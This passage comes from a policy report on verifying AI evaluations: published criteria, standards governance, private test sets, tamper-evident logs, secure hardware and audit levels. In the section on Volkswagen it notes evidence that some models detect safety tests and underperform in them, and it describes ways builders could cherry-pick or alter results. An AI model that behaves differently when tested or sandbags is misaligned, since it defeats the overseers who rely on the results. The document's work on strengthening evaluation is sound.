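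A central fund has a different weakness. If an AI company influences one assessor, the others may still report honestly, but anyone who controls the fund can influence all of them at once. Recent events in the US government make this a serious concern. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, which had worked with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement, were recently told to report informally to a White House office. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) adds that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. In April its director lost the job within days of starting.

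Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. But a federal clearinghouse with the power to assign every audit would be a more attractive target for political pressure than a small testing centre. Siegel Singh, who helped write the clearinghouse proposal, told the agency she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

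Fixed terms, an income from fees, published rules and random assignment of assessors would all make a fund harder to control. If the administrator draws names at random from a list of qualified assessors, neither a company nor a minister can choose an assessor they favour. They would have to influence the list itself, which outsiders can watch more easily than hundreds of separate decisions.

Random assignment works only if everyone on the list can do the job. In Gujarat, one competent auditor could measure chimney smoke about as well as another. But an assessor who is good at testing whether a model can hack into a computer may not know how to test whether it can help someone make a virus. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore qualify each IVO only for particular kinds of work and let several combine when none has all the skills needed. For some dangers, though, the list might contain only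 two or three assessors. An AI company could then guess which one it would get, and the assessors would know they would soon work with the same company again.

Repeat checks are harder in AI as well. The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and repeat the reading. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results vary more as systems become more complex. Two careful teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and if a fund punished one for disagreeing with the other, assessors might learn to copy each other. A fund could start with repeat checks on tests with a clear outcome, such as whether a model broke into a simulated network. For broader judgements about risk, it could pay a second team to examine the first team's evidence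 and explain where it disagreed.

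## What published criteria must contain

When criteria are vague, each assessor must decide what to test and how strictly, so two assessors can reach different verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake. Precise criteria remove much of that disagreement. If the standard-setter also publishes them before the test, neither the builder nor the assessor can choose criteria afterwards to suit the result.

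### Criteria fixed before the test

Suppose a company checks an unsafe model against five possible safety criteria, and the model has a 20% chance of meeting each one. If the company has to name its criterion beforehand, the model passes 20% of the time. If the company can pick after seeing all five results, the model passes if it meets any of them. That happens about 67% of the time if the results are statistically independent, even though all five criteria may be reasonable.

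Medicine has some evidence on how much it matters to choose the measure of success in advance. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other things changed over those decades, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

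*Best Practice* (2026), the first joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly called the network of AI safety institutes), treats advance registration as best practice for AI too. Assessors should document and approve their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start setting up the model for testing.

Assessors also need to set aside some questions for the final test. They often have to adjust the instructions they give a model to get its best performance, but if they do this with the same questions that produce the reported score, the score will be too high. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest only once, at the end.

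### What the criteria have to settle

| Part | What readers need to know |
|---|---|
| Quantity | What exactly the test measures |
| Scope | Which version, safeguards, languages and uses the result covers, and what it leaves out |
| Procedure | The settings, the tools and the number of attempts |
| Scoring rule | How an answer becomes a mark, and how the marks become a result |
| Pass mark | What level is acceptable, or that there is no pass mark |
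| Uncertainty | How large the margin of error is, and what happens if the pass mark falls inside it |
| Version history | What changed, when, and which results belong to which version |
| Changes and appeals | Who can change the criteria, with how much notice, and how to contest a result |

Standard-setters can easily forget to address uncertainty in their criteria. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If the pass mark is 80%, one assessor could pass the model because it scored 83%, and another could fail it because its true ability may be below 80%.

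The interval also depends on what the score is meant to represent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). The Canadian interval is about generalised accuracy, which is usually what a customer cares about.

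The International Network recommends recording version history with numbers such as 1.0.0. The first number changes when the test's design changes significantly, the second when someone adds or adjusts material, and the third when someone fixes a fault. A reader who sees one result from version 1.4.2 and another from 2.0.0 then knows not to compare them directly.

An appeals process has to cover wrongly passed answers as well as wrongly failed ones. A builder should be able to object that a test marked a correct answer as wrong, as happened in SWE-bench Verified. But if only builders can appeal, almost every successful appeal will raise a score, and the test will become more lenient over time. Customers and members of the public should therefore be able to object that a test passed a bad answer.

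### A vague criterion rewritten

"The model is robust to misuse" is a typical vague criterion. One assessor could send the model 50 obvious requests for malicious software and pass it. Another could hire professional hackers for a month and fail it. Both would have applied the criterion correctly. For cyberattacks, a more useful version might read:

- This criterion measures how often the system gives usable help with five listed kinds of cyberattack. It covers the named public version, with its normal safeguards, in English and Spanish.
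- The assessor draws 1,000 requests at random from a private collection and tries each one five times, using the published settings.
- Two graders mark every answer against a published guide, which defines "usable help" with examples. A third grader settles disagreements. A request counts as a failure if any of the five answers gives usable help.
- The system passes if no more than three of the 1,000 requests are failures.
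- This is version 1.0, dated 1 March 2027. Any change takes effect after 60 days' public notice. Anyone may appeal to a named panel.

The numbers are only illustrative, but details such as the five attempts matter a great deal. If a system gives usable help with a particular request 10% of the time, an attacker who asks five times has a 41% chance of getting it. A test with a single attempt would therefore make the system look much safer than it is against anyone willing to ask again.

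The limit of three failures allows for chance. A system that truly fails on 1% of such requests would pass only about once in every 100 tests. If the limit were simply "fewer than 1% of the requests tested", it would allow nine failures, and the same system would pass almost half the time. The stricter limit is still fair to good systems, since one that truly fails on 0.1% of requests would pass about 98% of the time.

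Assessors could still disagree about what counts as usable help. To check this in advance, two of them could mark the same 200 sample answers and compare their marks. If they often disagree, the guide needs more work before anyone uses it to pass or fail a product.

The rewritten criterion covers much less than the original. A system that meets it may still help with a sixth kind of attack, or respond differently in Hindi. It may also refuse every request, including legitimate ones from people who defend computer networks, so it would need a second test for usefulness. A buyer can now see these limits, which the old wording hid.

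### Rules for fair drafting

Somebody still has to decide whether the limit should be three failures or thirty. Standards bodies have rules about who takes part in such decisions and how. Some of these rules come from trade policy, because a country can use an unusual product standard to keep out foreign goods. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must use international standards as the basis for their technical regulations (Hennessy and Mügge, *European standardization in flux*, 2026).

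In 2000 a WTO committee agreed on six principles for writing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. Under these principles, standards bodies should publish their proposals early enough for people to comment, and should not favour a particular supplier, country or region.

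The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits organisations that write US standards, is more specific. Its *Essential Requirements* open participation to anyone the standard directly and materially affects. For a safety standard, the usual test of balance is that no interest group, such as manufacturers, has more than a third of the seats. Consensus requires more than a simple majority but not unanimity, and the committee must consider objections and try to resolve them. The organisation must also have a written appeals process.

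Under the one-third rule, the five AI companies imagined earlier, which all voted against a stricter safety threshold, could sit together only on a committee of at least 15 people. The other members would then hold at least two-thirds of the votes. But an industry can still get its way on a balanced committee if the other members lack the time or technical knowledge to challenge it.

### The European AI standards

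The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. Two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the detailed standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the European Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers.

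JTC 21 is open in the sense that many people take part. Hennessy and Mügge report more than 1,000 experts, including academics, members of civil society groups and employees of large technology companies. Its formal members are national standards bodies.

It is much harder to tell whether the committee is balanced. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The group had asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations and was told that it held no documents showing them. The Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. They can advise on the law but cannot vote, and they do not draft the standards. The Commission also requires a report every six months on how CEN and CENELEC have helped small companies and civil society take part.

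None of this shows that the companies dominate. But outsiders cannot apply anything like ANSI's one-third rule without knowing who employs the experts and, for consultants, who their clients are. CEN and CENELEC could publish a list of these employers and clients at little cost.

CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the process for reaching consensus. A draft normally goes through a public consultation, called an Enquiry, and then a Formal Vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) explained that AI standards could skip the vote if the Enquiry went well, and that the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The two organisations called this exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that critics think the faster process, which also uses a smaller drafting group, weakens consensus, and that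 drafters within the two organisations say it is likely to do serious harm. The critics have a good point about the comments, because someone who finds a serious fault during the Enquiry may see the standard published with the fault still in it.

After the Commission has cited a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A job applicant whom an AI system has wrongly rejected cannot appeal this way, and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

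The committee has worked slowly even with the shortcuts. The standards were originally due in April 2025, according to a presentation from the Council of the EU, although Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* gives the missed deadline as August 2025. A later request moved the deadline to August 2026, when the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay partly to the committee's size and diversity, so the openness that makes a standard fair can also delay it.

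The first of the standards came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems. It covers how a company manages its work and applies to every sector, so it is unlikely to set an acceptable error rate for, say, hiring software. The National Law Review reported that the EU also postponed the duties themselves to December 2027 and August 2028, in a change that took effect in July 2026.

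In the meantime, AI companies are deciding for themselves what the law's general terms require. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, warns that their internal documents may become the working definition of compliance, because courts will have little else to consult. The postponement reduces this danger by giving the committee time to finish, but it also gives companies more time to build products around their own definitions, which may make them more likely to resist a stricter standard later. Companies also risk having a court reject what they wrote.

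American employment law offers an example of a public criterion that gives the same answer to anyone with the hiring figures. Federal guidelines from 1978 include a four-fifths rule for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below four-fifths and so counts as a warning sign. The rule is crude, and small numbers can make it misleading. Just Security notes that the guidelines were designed for paper-and-pencil tests and that nobody has written an equivalent for AI hiring tools.

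The journal also cites the Dutch tax authority, whose risk-scoring algorithm helped it wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. There was no published error limit that could have forced a correction. Such a limit would have helped only if someone had measured the errors and had the power to stop the programme.

### Volkswagen and predictable tests

The main objection to publishing criteria is that builders can prepare for the test instead of improving the product. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars. American regulators measured emissions in a laboratory by running each car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software checked for signs of a test, such as a steering wheel that nobody turned, and ran the full pollution controls only when it found them.

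Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference in 2014 by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit. California's regulator then ran its own tests, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

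Volkswagen could cheat because the test conditions were predictable. The published limit helped to expose the company because the researchers could compare the cars' emissions with it. The EU has since added a road test for new types of car. Its rules specify a mix of town, country and motorway driving but no fixed route, so a manufacturer knows what the car must achieve but not the exact journey.

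*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI makes the problem worse. Volkswagen's engineers had to understand the emissions test and write software to defeat it, but an AI model can become good at a test without anyone intending it, because companies train models and choose between them partly by their scores. A rising score may then reflect familiarity with the test more than real improvement.

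Taking a test does not normally change a model's weights, so the article goes too far in claiming that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way. The model benefits later, if its builder trains it on the questions or uses the results to pick a version. This matters for the remedy because an assessor can limit what the builder learns.

But a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 pointed to evidence that some models underperform in safety tests, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). The International Network tells assessors to report any sign that a model has detected the test, and warns that this can happen without the model's output mentioning it. New questions will not prevent this if they still look like test questions. The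 nearest equivalent to testing cars on real roads is checking how the system behaves with real users after release.

Gasser and co-authors also want every major evaluation to expire unless someone confirms that it still works. Standard-setters could easily add an expiry date to the version history. They could also publish the signs that would trigger an early review, such as a sudden jump in scores or a growing gap between test results and experience in use.

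### Public rules and private questions

A test can have public rules and private questions, as a school exam does. Students know the syllabus, the length of the exam and how examiners will mark it, but they don't see the questions in advance.

NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of this kind, in July 2026. According to NIST (2026), outside organisations contribute private datasets, AI developers volunteer models to be tested on them, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the results. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests and their test plans and scoring measures. In August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* showed scores for one unnamed example model. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

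| Task | Trials | Measure | Example model's score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images from quantum dots, tiny devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Checking whether software has correctly identified genetic variants | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) |
| Spotting public safety events in video frames | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |

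The published scoring rule helps a reader interpret the genetics result. The measure averages the false positive and false negative rates, so tossing a coin would score about 0.5. The example model did slightly worse than chance. The video score is a weighted combination of missed events and false alarms. The weights reflect a judgement about whether it is worse to miss a fire or to send out a fire engine unnecessarily, so they need to be public as well.

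NIST says it will post results for every system that developers submit, along with the organisation's name. A company therefore cannot try several versions and reveal only the best, as companies could on Chatbot Arena. It can still avoid a bad result by not taking part. The tests have no pass mark, and NIST warns in its *AITE FAQ* that a result on these few tasks may not carry over to new ones. A certifier might use AITE's measurements, but AITE does not itself certify systems.

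### Who should keep the questions

The builder clearly should not keep the test questions, and neither should anyone who has to share them with the builder, as FrontierMath showed. ISED suggests impartial third parties, including the government institutes in the international network. Canada's own institute belongs to that network, so ISED is not entirely disinterested, but the institutes do not sell AI models.

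Whoever holds the test questions also has to keep them secret while using them. If the model runs on the builder's computers, the builder receives every question during the test. The assessor can ask the builder to promise to delete the questions, or can run the model on the assessor's own computers, which requires the builder to hand over a valuable product. NIST protects both the data and the models in AITE as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. A simpler method is to use each set of questions once and then publish it, but someone then has to keep writing new ones.

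A serious disadvantage of private questions is that outsiders cannot find the bad ones. OpenAI's engineers found faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tasks. A keeper should therefore let a second organisation inspect a sample in confidence and publish questions once they are no longer in use.

Keeping some questions private also helps to detect whether a model was trained on the public ones. Suppose a test has 500 public and 500 private questions of equal difficulty. If a model scores 85% on the public half and 70% on the private half, it was probably trained on the public questions or on material based on them, since chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points. ISED says assessors still disagree about how much to withhold, but that a small private portion is not enough, because developers can use the public questions to generate similar ones for training.

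### What to disclose and what to withhold

The institutes have not fully agreed on what assessors should publish. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) lists transparent methods as an area of consensus and what to share as an open question. The network's joint guidance followed in July, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the more detailed advice on disclosure came from Canada alone.

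The Canadian advice is to publish as much as possible by default. ISED asks assessors to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact version and settings of the system, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. It recommends withholding three kinds of material:

- Questions and answers that contain dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon. The assessor should instead describe how it created and checked them, perhaps with harmless invented examples.
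- Methods that got past a model's safeguards. The builder and trusted government bodies may need these in order to fix the problem, but publishing them would give attackers instructions.
- Enough of the test questions to stop developers from training on them.

A builder that is told about a weakness may block only the requests that the assessor reported and leave similar ones working. The assessor should therefore check the repair with requests that the builder has not seen.

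For the most dangerous abilities, even some of the rules may have to stay secret. A marking guide for a biological weapons test has to identify the difficult steps and describe a correct answer, which could help someone trying to make a weapon. A standard-setter can still publish the general scope, the number of questions, the pass mark and the qualifications of the graders. It can also give a copy of the guide to a second trusted body before the test begins, so that nobody can change it later without being noticed.

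This reasoning does not justify keeping a whole testing scheme secret. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported in September that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued US federal agencies over how little they had disclosed about the government's voluntary framework for testing AI models. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House's cyber office later declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some of those documents may contain details that would help attackers, but the government could remove those details and publish the rest, including what it tests for and what counts as a bad result. Until it does, a customer who hears that a model has been through government testing cannot tell whether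 the test was difficult.

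## How a chain of evidence lets outsiders check a result

Outsiders who rely on a test result need records that trace the published claim back to the test itself. Without them, they can read every criterion for the test and still not know whether the reported result came from it. Someone may have run an older version of the model, dropped some of the questions or copied the wrong number into a press release.

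Laboratories that measure physical quantities already keep records that let outsiders check their results. If a laboratory reports that a kettle's handle reached 50°C, it can show that it checked its thermometer against a more accurate one, which had itself been checked against a national institute's. The institute's thermometer follows the international definition of the kelvin. Specialists call this metrological traceability, meaning an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations that links a reading to a reference.

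Every calibration adds some uncertainty. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.01°C at the national institute, 0.05°C for the better thermometer and 0.3°C for the laboratory's own. If the errors are independent, the total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares of these three figures, or about 0.3°C. The handle is therefore safely below the 55°C limit, and a buyer abroad can compare the reading with one from any other traceable laboratory.

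AI tests have no shared unit like the kelvin. In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, for example, models must find faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one answer, and its models o1 and o3 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both models in its recommended format, in which the model must pick every correct answer. There o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* No formula converts scores from one format to the other, and o3 outscored o1 only in SecureBio's format.

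METR's time horizon comes closer to a physical measurement, because an hour is the same everywhere. But the result still depends on which tasks METR chose and the skill of the people it timed. For now, outsiders can trace an AI result back to the records of a particular test, but not to a shared unit.

### The links in the chain

The table lists eight links between a model and a published claim. Some of the records include a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from a file. The code changes if anyone edits the file.

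| Link | What can go wrong | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | The builder tests one version and sells another | A fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), with the safeguards and date |
| Harness and settings | Someone gives the model extra tools or more attempts | The harness code, and a settings file saved with every run |
| Test items | Someone replaces hard questions or uses an easier format | A fingerprint of the question file from before the test |
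| Raw transcripts | Someone edits an answer, or deletes a bad run and repeats it | A log that numbers each run as it starts |
| Grading | Someone changes the marking guide after seeing the answers | The dated guide, the identity of the graders and every individual mark |
| Exclusions | Someone drops questions that lowered the score | A list of dropped questions with reasons and dates |
| Calculation | Someone reports the best run as if it were the average | The script that turns marks into a score |
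| Published claim | A press release claims more than the test covered | A reference from the claim to the exact result, and a history of changes |

One bad link makes the claim wrong. If each of the eight links had an independent 95% chance of being sound, all eight would be sound only about 66% of the time.

Many breaks in the chain of evidence are innocent, and some are visible in published results. The post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* examines a chart of SWE-bench Verified scores in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where only the scores for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were comparable with each other. Anthropic also switched between averaging 5 and 10 attempts on a science test called GPQA. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers from one model, then the most common of 8 from a later one. It seems to have dropped this method by GPT-5,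 when it let the model use tools. Each choice may have been reasonable, but a reader who compares the scores is partly comparing methods.

### Fingerprints and logs

A hash function is a public recipe for making the fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. An assessor can use this to commit to a test without revealing it:

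1. The assessor puts the questions, marking guide and scoring script into one file, adds a long random number and computes the hash.
2. It publishes the hash before the test, somewhere that other people keep copies.
3. It runs the test.
4. Afterwards it publishes the file, or shows it to a second trusted body. Anyone with the file can compute the hash again, and a match means that nobody has changed it.

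The random number stops the builder from guessing the pass mark. If the file contained only "The pass mark is 80%", the builder could hash that sentence with every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which hash matched.

A dishonest assessor could also publish 20 hashes for 20 different pass marks and later reveal only the one that suits the result. A commitment is therefore weak evidence unless outsiders can see every other commitment the assessor made for the same test.

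Hashes can protect the record of the test as well. The software adds an entry to a log whenever a run starts, a model answers or a grader gives a mark, and each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone deletes entry 41, the hash in entry 42 no longer matches the entry before it. The assessor can also add a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check.

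The keeper of the log could still rewrite everything from entry 41 onwards and sign it again. To guard against this, the software can send the latest hash every few minutes to an outside time-stamping service, which signs it along with the time. A rewritten log would then conflict with the service's signed records. The service receives only a short code, so the process needs few resources and reveals nothing about the test.

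But a log can't reveal a run that nobody entered in it. If a builder first tries the test on another computer, the official log will show no sign of it. The builder may also have loaded the wrong model at the start, in which case the log will accurately record the wrong model's answers.

### Tests inside secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the owner of the computer should be unable to read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that runs AI tests inside one. It works as follows:

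1. The assessor and a regulator agree on the questions and the testing software.
2. The sealed area starts up with published software and creates a new encryption key. The hardware signs a statement identifying both, which the builder and the assessor check before sending anything.
3. The builder sends the encrypted model and the assessor sends the encrypted questions. Only the sealed area can decrypt them.
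4. The sealed area runs the test and releases only the overall result.
5. The hardware signs a second statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the software and the questions. This goes into a public log.

The builder never sees the test questions and the assessor never sees the model's weights, so neither has to trust the other with them. Later, each reply to a customer can come with a signed statement showing that the reply came from the model that got the test result.

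The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on Amazon's cloud at 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost came from running the model on a general-purpose processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics processors to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold.

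Compression is a more serious problem for safety tests. To fit the model into the sealed area, Schnabl and colleagues had to store its weights less precisely. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the full model scored 58.9% on the graphics processor. Their method can show that the compressed model came from the full one, and they treat testing the compressed model as a valid approximation of testing the full one. But in a test for dangerous abilities, a similar gap could make the full model look safer than it is.

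Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack the sealed areas inside it. The same test can run on hardware from several companies, so that readers can choose which company's signature to trust. But then a flaw in any one company's hardware could leak the model or the questions.

Larger trials have begun. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system of this kind on secure Nvidia processors, though only with small models that were not in commercial use. Anthropic has also described similar servers as a way to protect its models' weights and its users' data.

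### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a builder show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing one of the inputs, such as the weights. The builder's software turns the calculation into equations that hold only if every step was right. The checking software then tests the equations at points the builder could not predict. If any step was wrong, the equations fail at almost every point, so the calculation has almost no chance of passing.

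In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that uses this method to show which model produced a reply. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the reply can check the proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that an assessor could use it to confirm that customers get the model it tested.

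Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Making the proof takes about 70 to 95 times as much graphics processor time as running the model normally. This is still a large improvement on an earlier system, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). These are Anthropic's own measurements, but the code is public, so others can repeat them.

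At that rate, an outsider could check the replies to a test of 500 short questions. The proofs would fill about 9.5 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take under two and a half hours. The outsider could then run the published scoring script on the replies. FlashProve does not cover marks given by human experts, and its limit of 1,024 tokens rules out tests in which a model works for hours.

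FlashProve's proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one people normally use. This version calculates in whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token, whereas commercial services usually use decimals and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's choices at every token. An honest provider would therefore fail a strict check today unless it changed how it runs the model, and looser checks give weaker assurance.

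The software may have faults of its own. Anthropic wrote a formal mathematical proof that the method is secure, but does not promise that its paper, the formal version and the working code match. Help Net Security notes that somebody has to compare them by hand.

Faster methods give less certainty. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes one that was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on Llama 2, an older and smaller model. It resists many kinds of cheating but does not offer the same guarantee as a zero-knowledge method. This weaker protection may be enough for routine checks, especially if a provider would lose a lot by getting caught once.

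### Re-scoring a random sample

Outsiders can check the grading without advanced cryptography by re-scoring some of the answers. Suppose a test produced 500 transcripts and someone altered 25 of them (5%) to improve the score. An outsider draws 60 transcripts at random and re-scores them against the original records.

Each draw has a 95% chance of picking an unaltered transcript, so the chance of missing every altered one in 60 draws is roughly 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6%. The exact figure is lower, about 3.8%, because the outsider doesn't draw the same transcript twice. Re-scoring 12% of the transcripts will therefore expose the alterations about 96 times out of 100.

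Alterations are much harder to find when there are fewer of them. If someone altered only 5 of the 500 transcripts, the outsider would miss them all about 53% of the time, and would need to re-score about 225 transcripts to bring that chance below 5%. Five alterations can change an average score by at most one percentage point, which rarely matters, but they could decide the result of a safety test that allows three failures in 1,000 requests. For a test like that, someone should re-score every transcript.

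The calculation fails if the builder picks the sample. A builder that knows which 25 transcripts it altered can hand over 60 of the other 475, or even all 475, and the outsider will find no alterations.

A builder can also cheat without choosing the transcripts. If it can secretly repeat the random draw, it will get a clean sample after about 27 attempts on average. If it learns which transcripts the outsider wants before handing anything over, it can restore only those originals. The builder should therefore publish a hash of every transcript first. The outsider should then draw the sample using random numbers that neither side controls, such as the results of a public lottery.

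Re-scoring also reveals honest disagreements. A vague marking guide will produce these in both directions, so if the outsider disagrees with 6 of the 60 marks and all six marks favour the builder, the outsider should ask for the rest of the transcripts.

### What builders report in practice

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts before publishing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist that builders can use to describe their tests of chemical and biological risk properly. Many of its 28 criteria match links in the chain. They cover the exact version of the model, the safeguards in place, the number of questions, the grading method and the number of runs. They also cover how long the company had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed.

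Some of these details could help a person trying to make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company give such details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Readers would then know that somebody outside the company had seen the details withheld from them.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the reporting separately and settled differences with a third. The companies could comment before publication.

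| Report | Criteria at least partly met, for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so each company could improve its reporting a lot by copying the others. None of the reports gave an example question, fully described how the company tried to get the best performance from the model, or stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

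Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it performed well. Leaving out scores from human experts changed how dangerous the model looked. When analysts added those scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and possibly level on the other three. One of these comparisons was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

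The three reports came out before the checklist, so their scores are weak evidence about reports from late 2026. The analysts chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so most other companies probably did worse in 2025. All three analysts helped write the checklist, so the same people set the standard and applied it, though they published their reasons for each score.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that their criteria cover how well a company reports a test, not how good the test was. A company could meet every criterion and still have made a mistake, or lied, about what it ran. To detect that, someone has to see the underlying records.

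### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, sorts audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much an auditor checks directly. The last column gives the paper's estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence in the conclusion | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Can question several versions of the model and switch off filters; sees a few internal documents | Finds obvious problems, but largely takes the company's word | Already |
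| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Finds carelessness and cherry-picked results, but can miss sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, and any process or decision | Finds most concealment, but not extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
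| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware inspections and visits at short notice | Finds deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

Brundage and co-authors estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for the largest AI companies. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they could gain from more auditing, but they say what each level would miss.

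In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the highest level that current practice reached. At that level an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 an auditor could add that it had repeated some of the company's own tests and got the same results. An AAL-2 auditor also compares statistical patterns in the models' outputs to confirm that the audited model is the one customers use. This is a less demanding, approximate version of the check that FlashProve is designed to provide.

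In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came closer to AAL-2 in duration and access than earlier practice had. METR's researchers received internal data from Anthropic over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they attributed much of the speed-up to AI.

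METR also compared the public version of an Anthropic risk report from August with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A reader with only the public version could not have discovered this.

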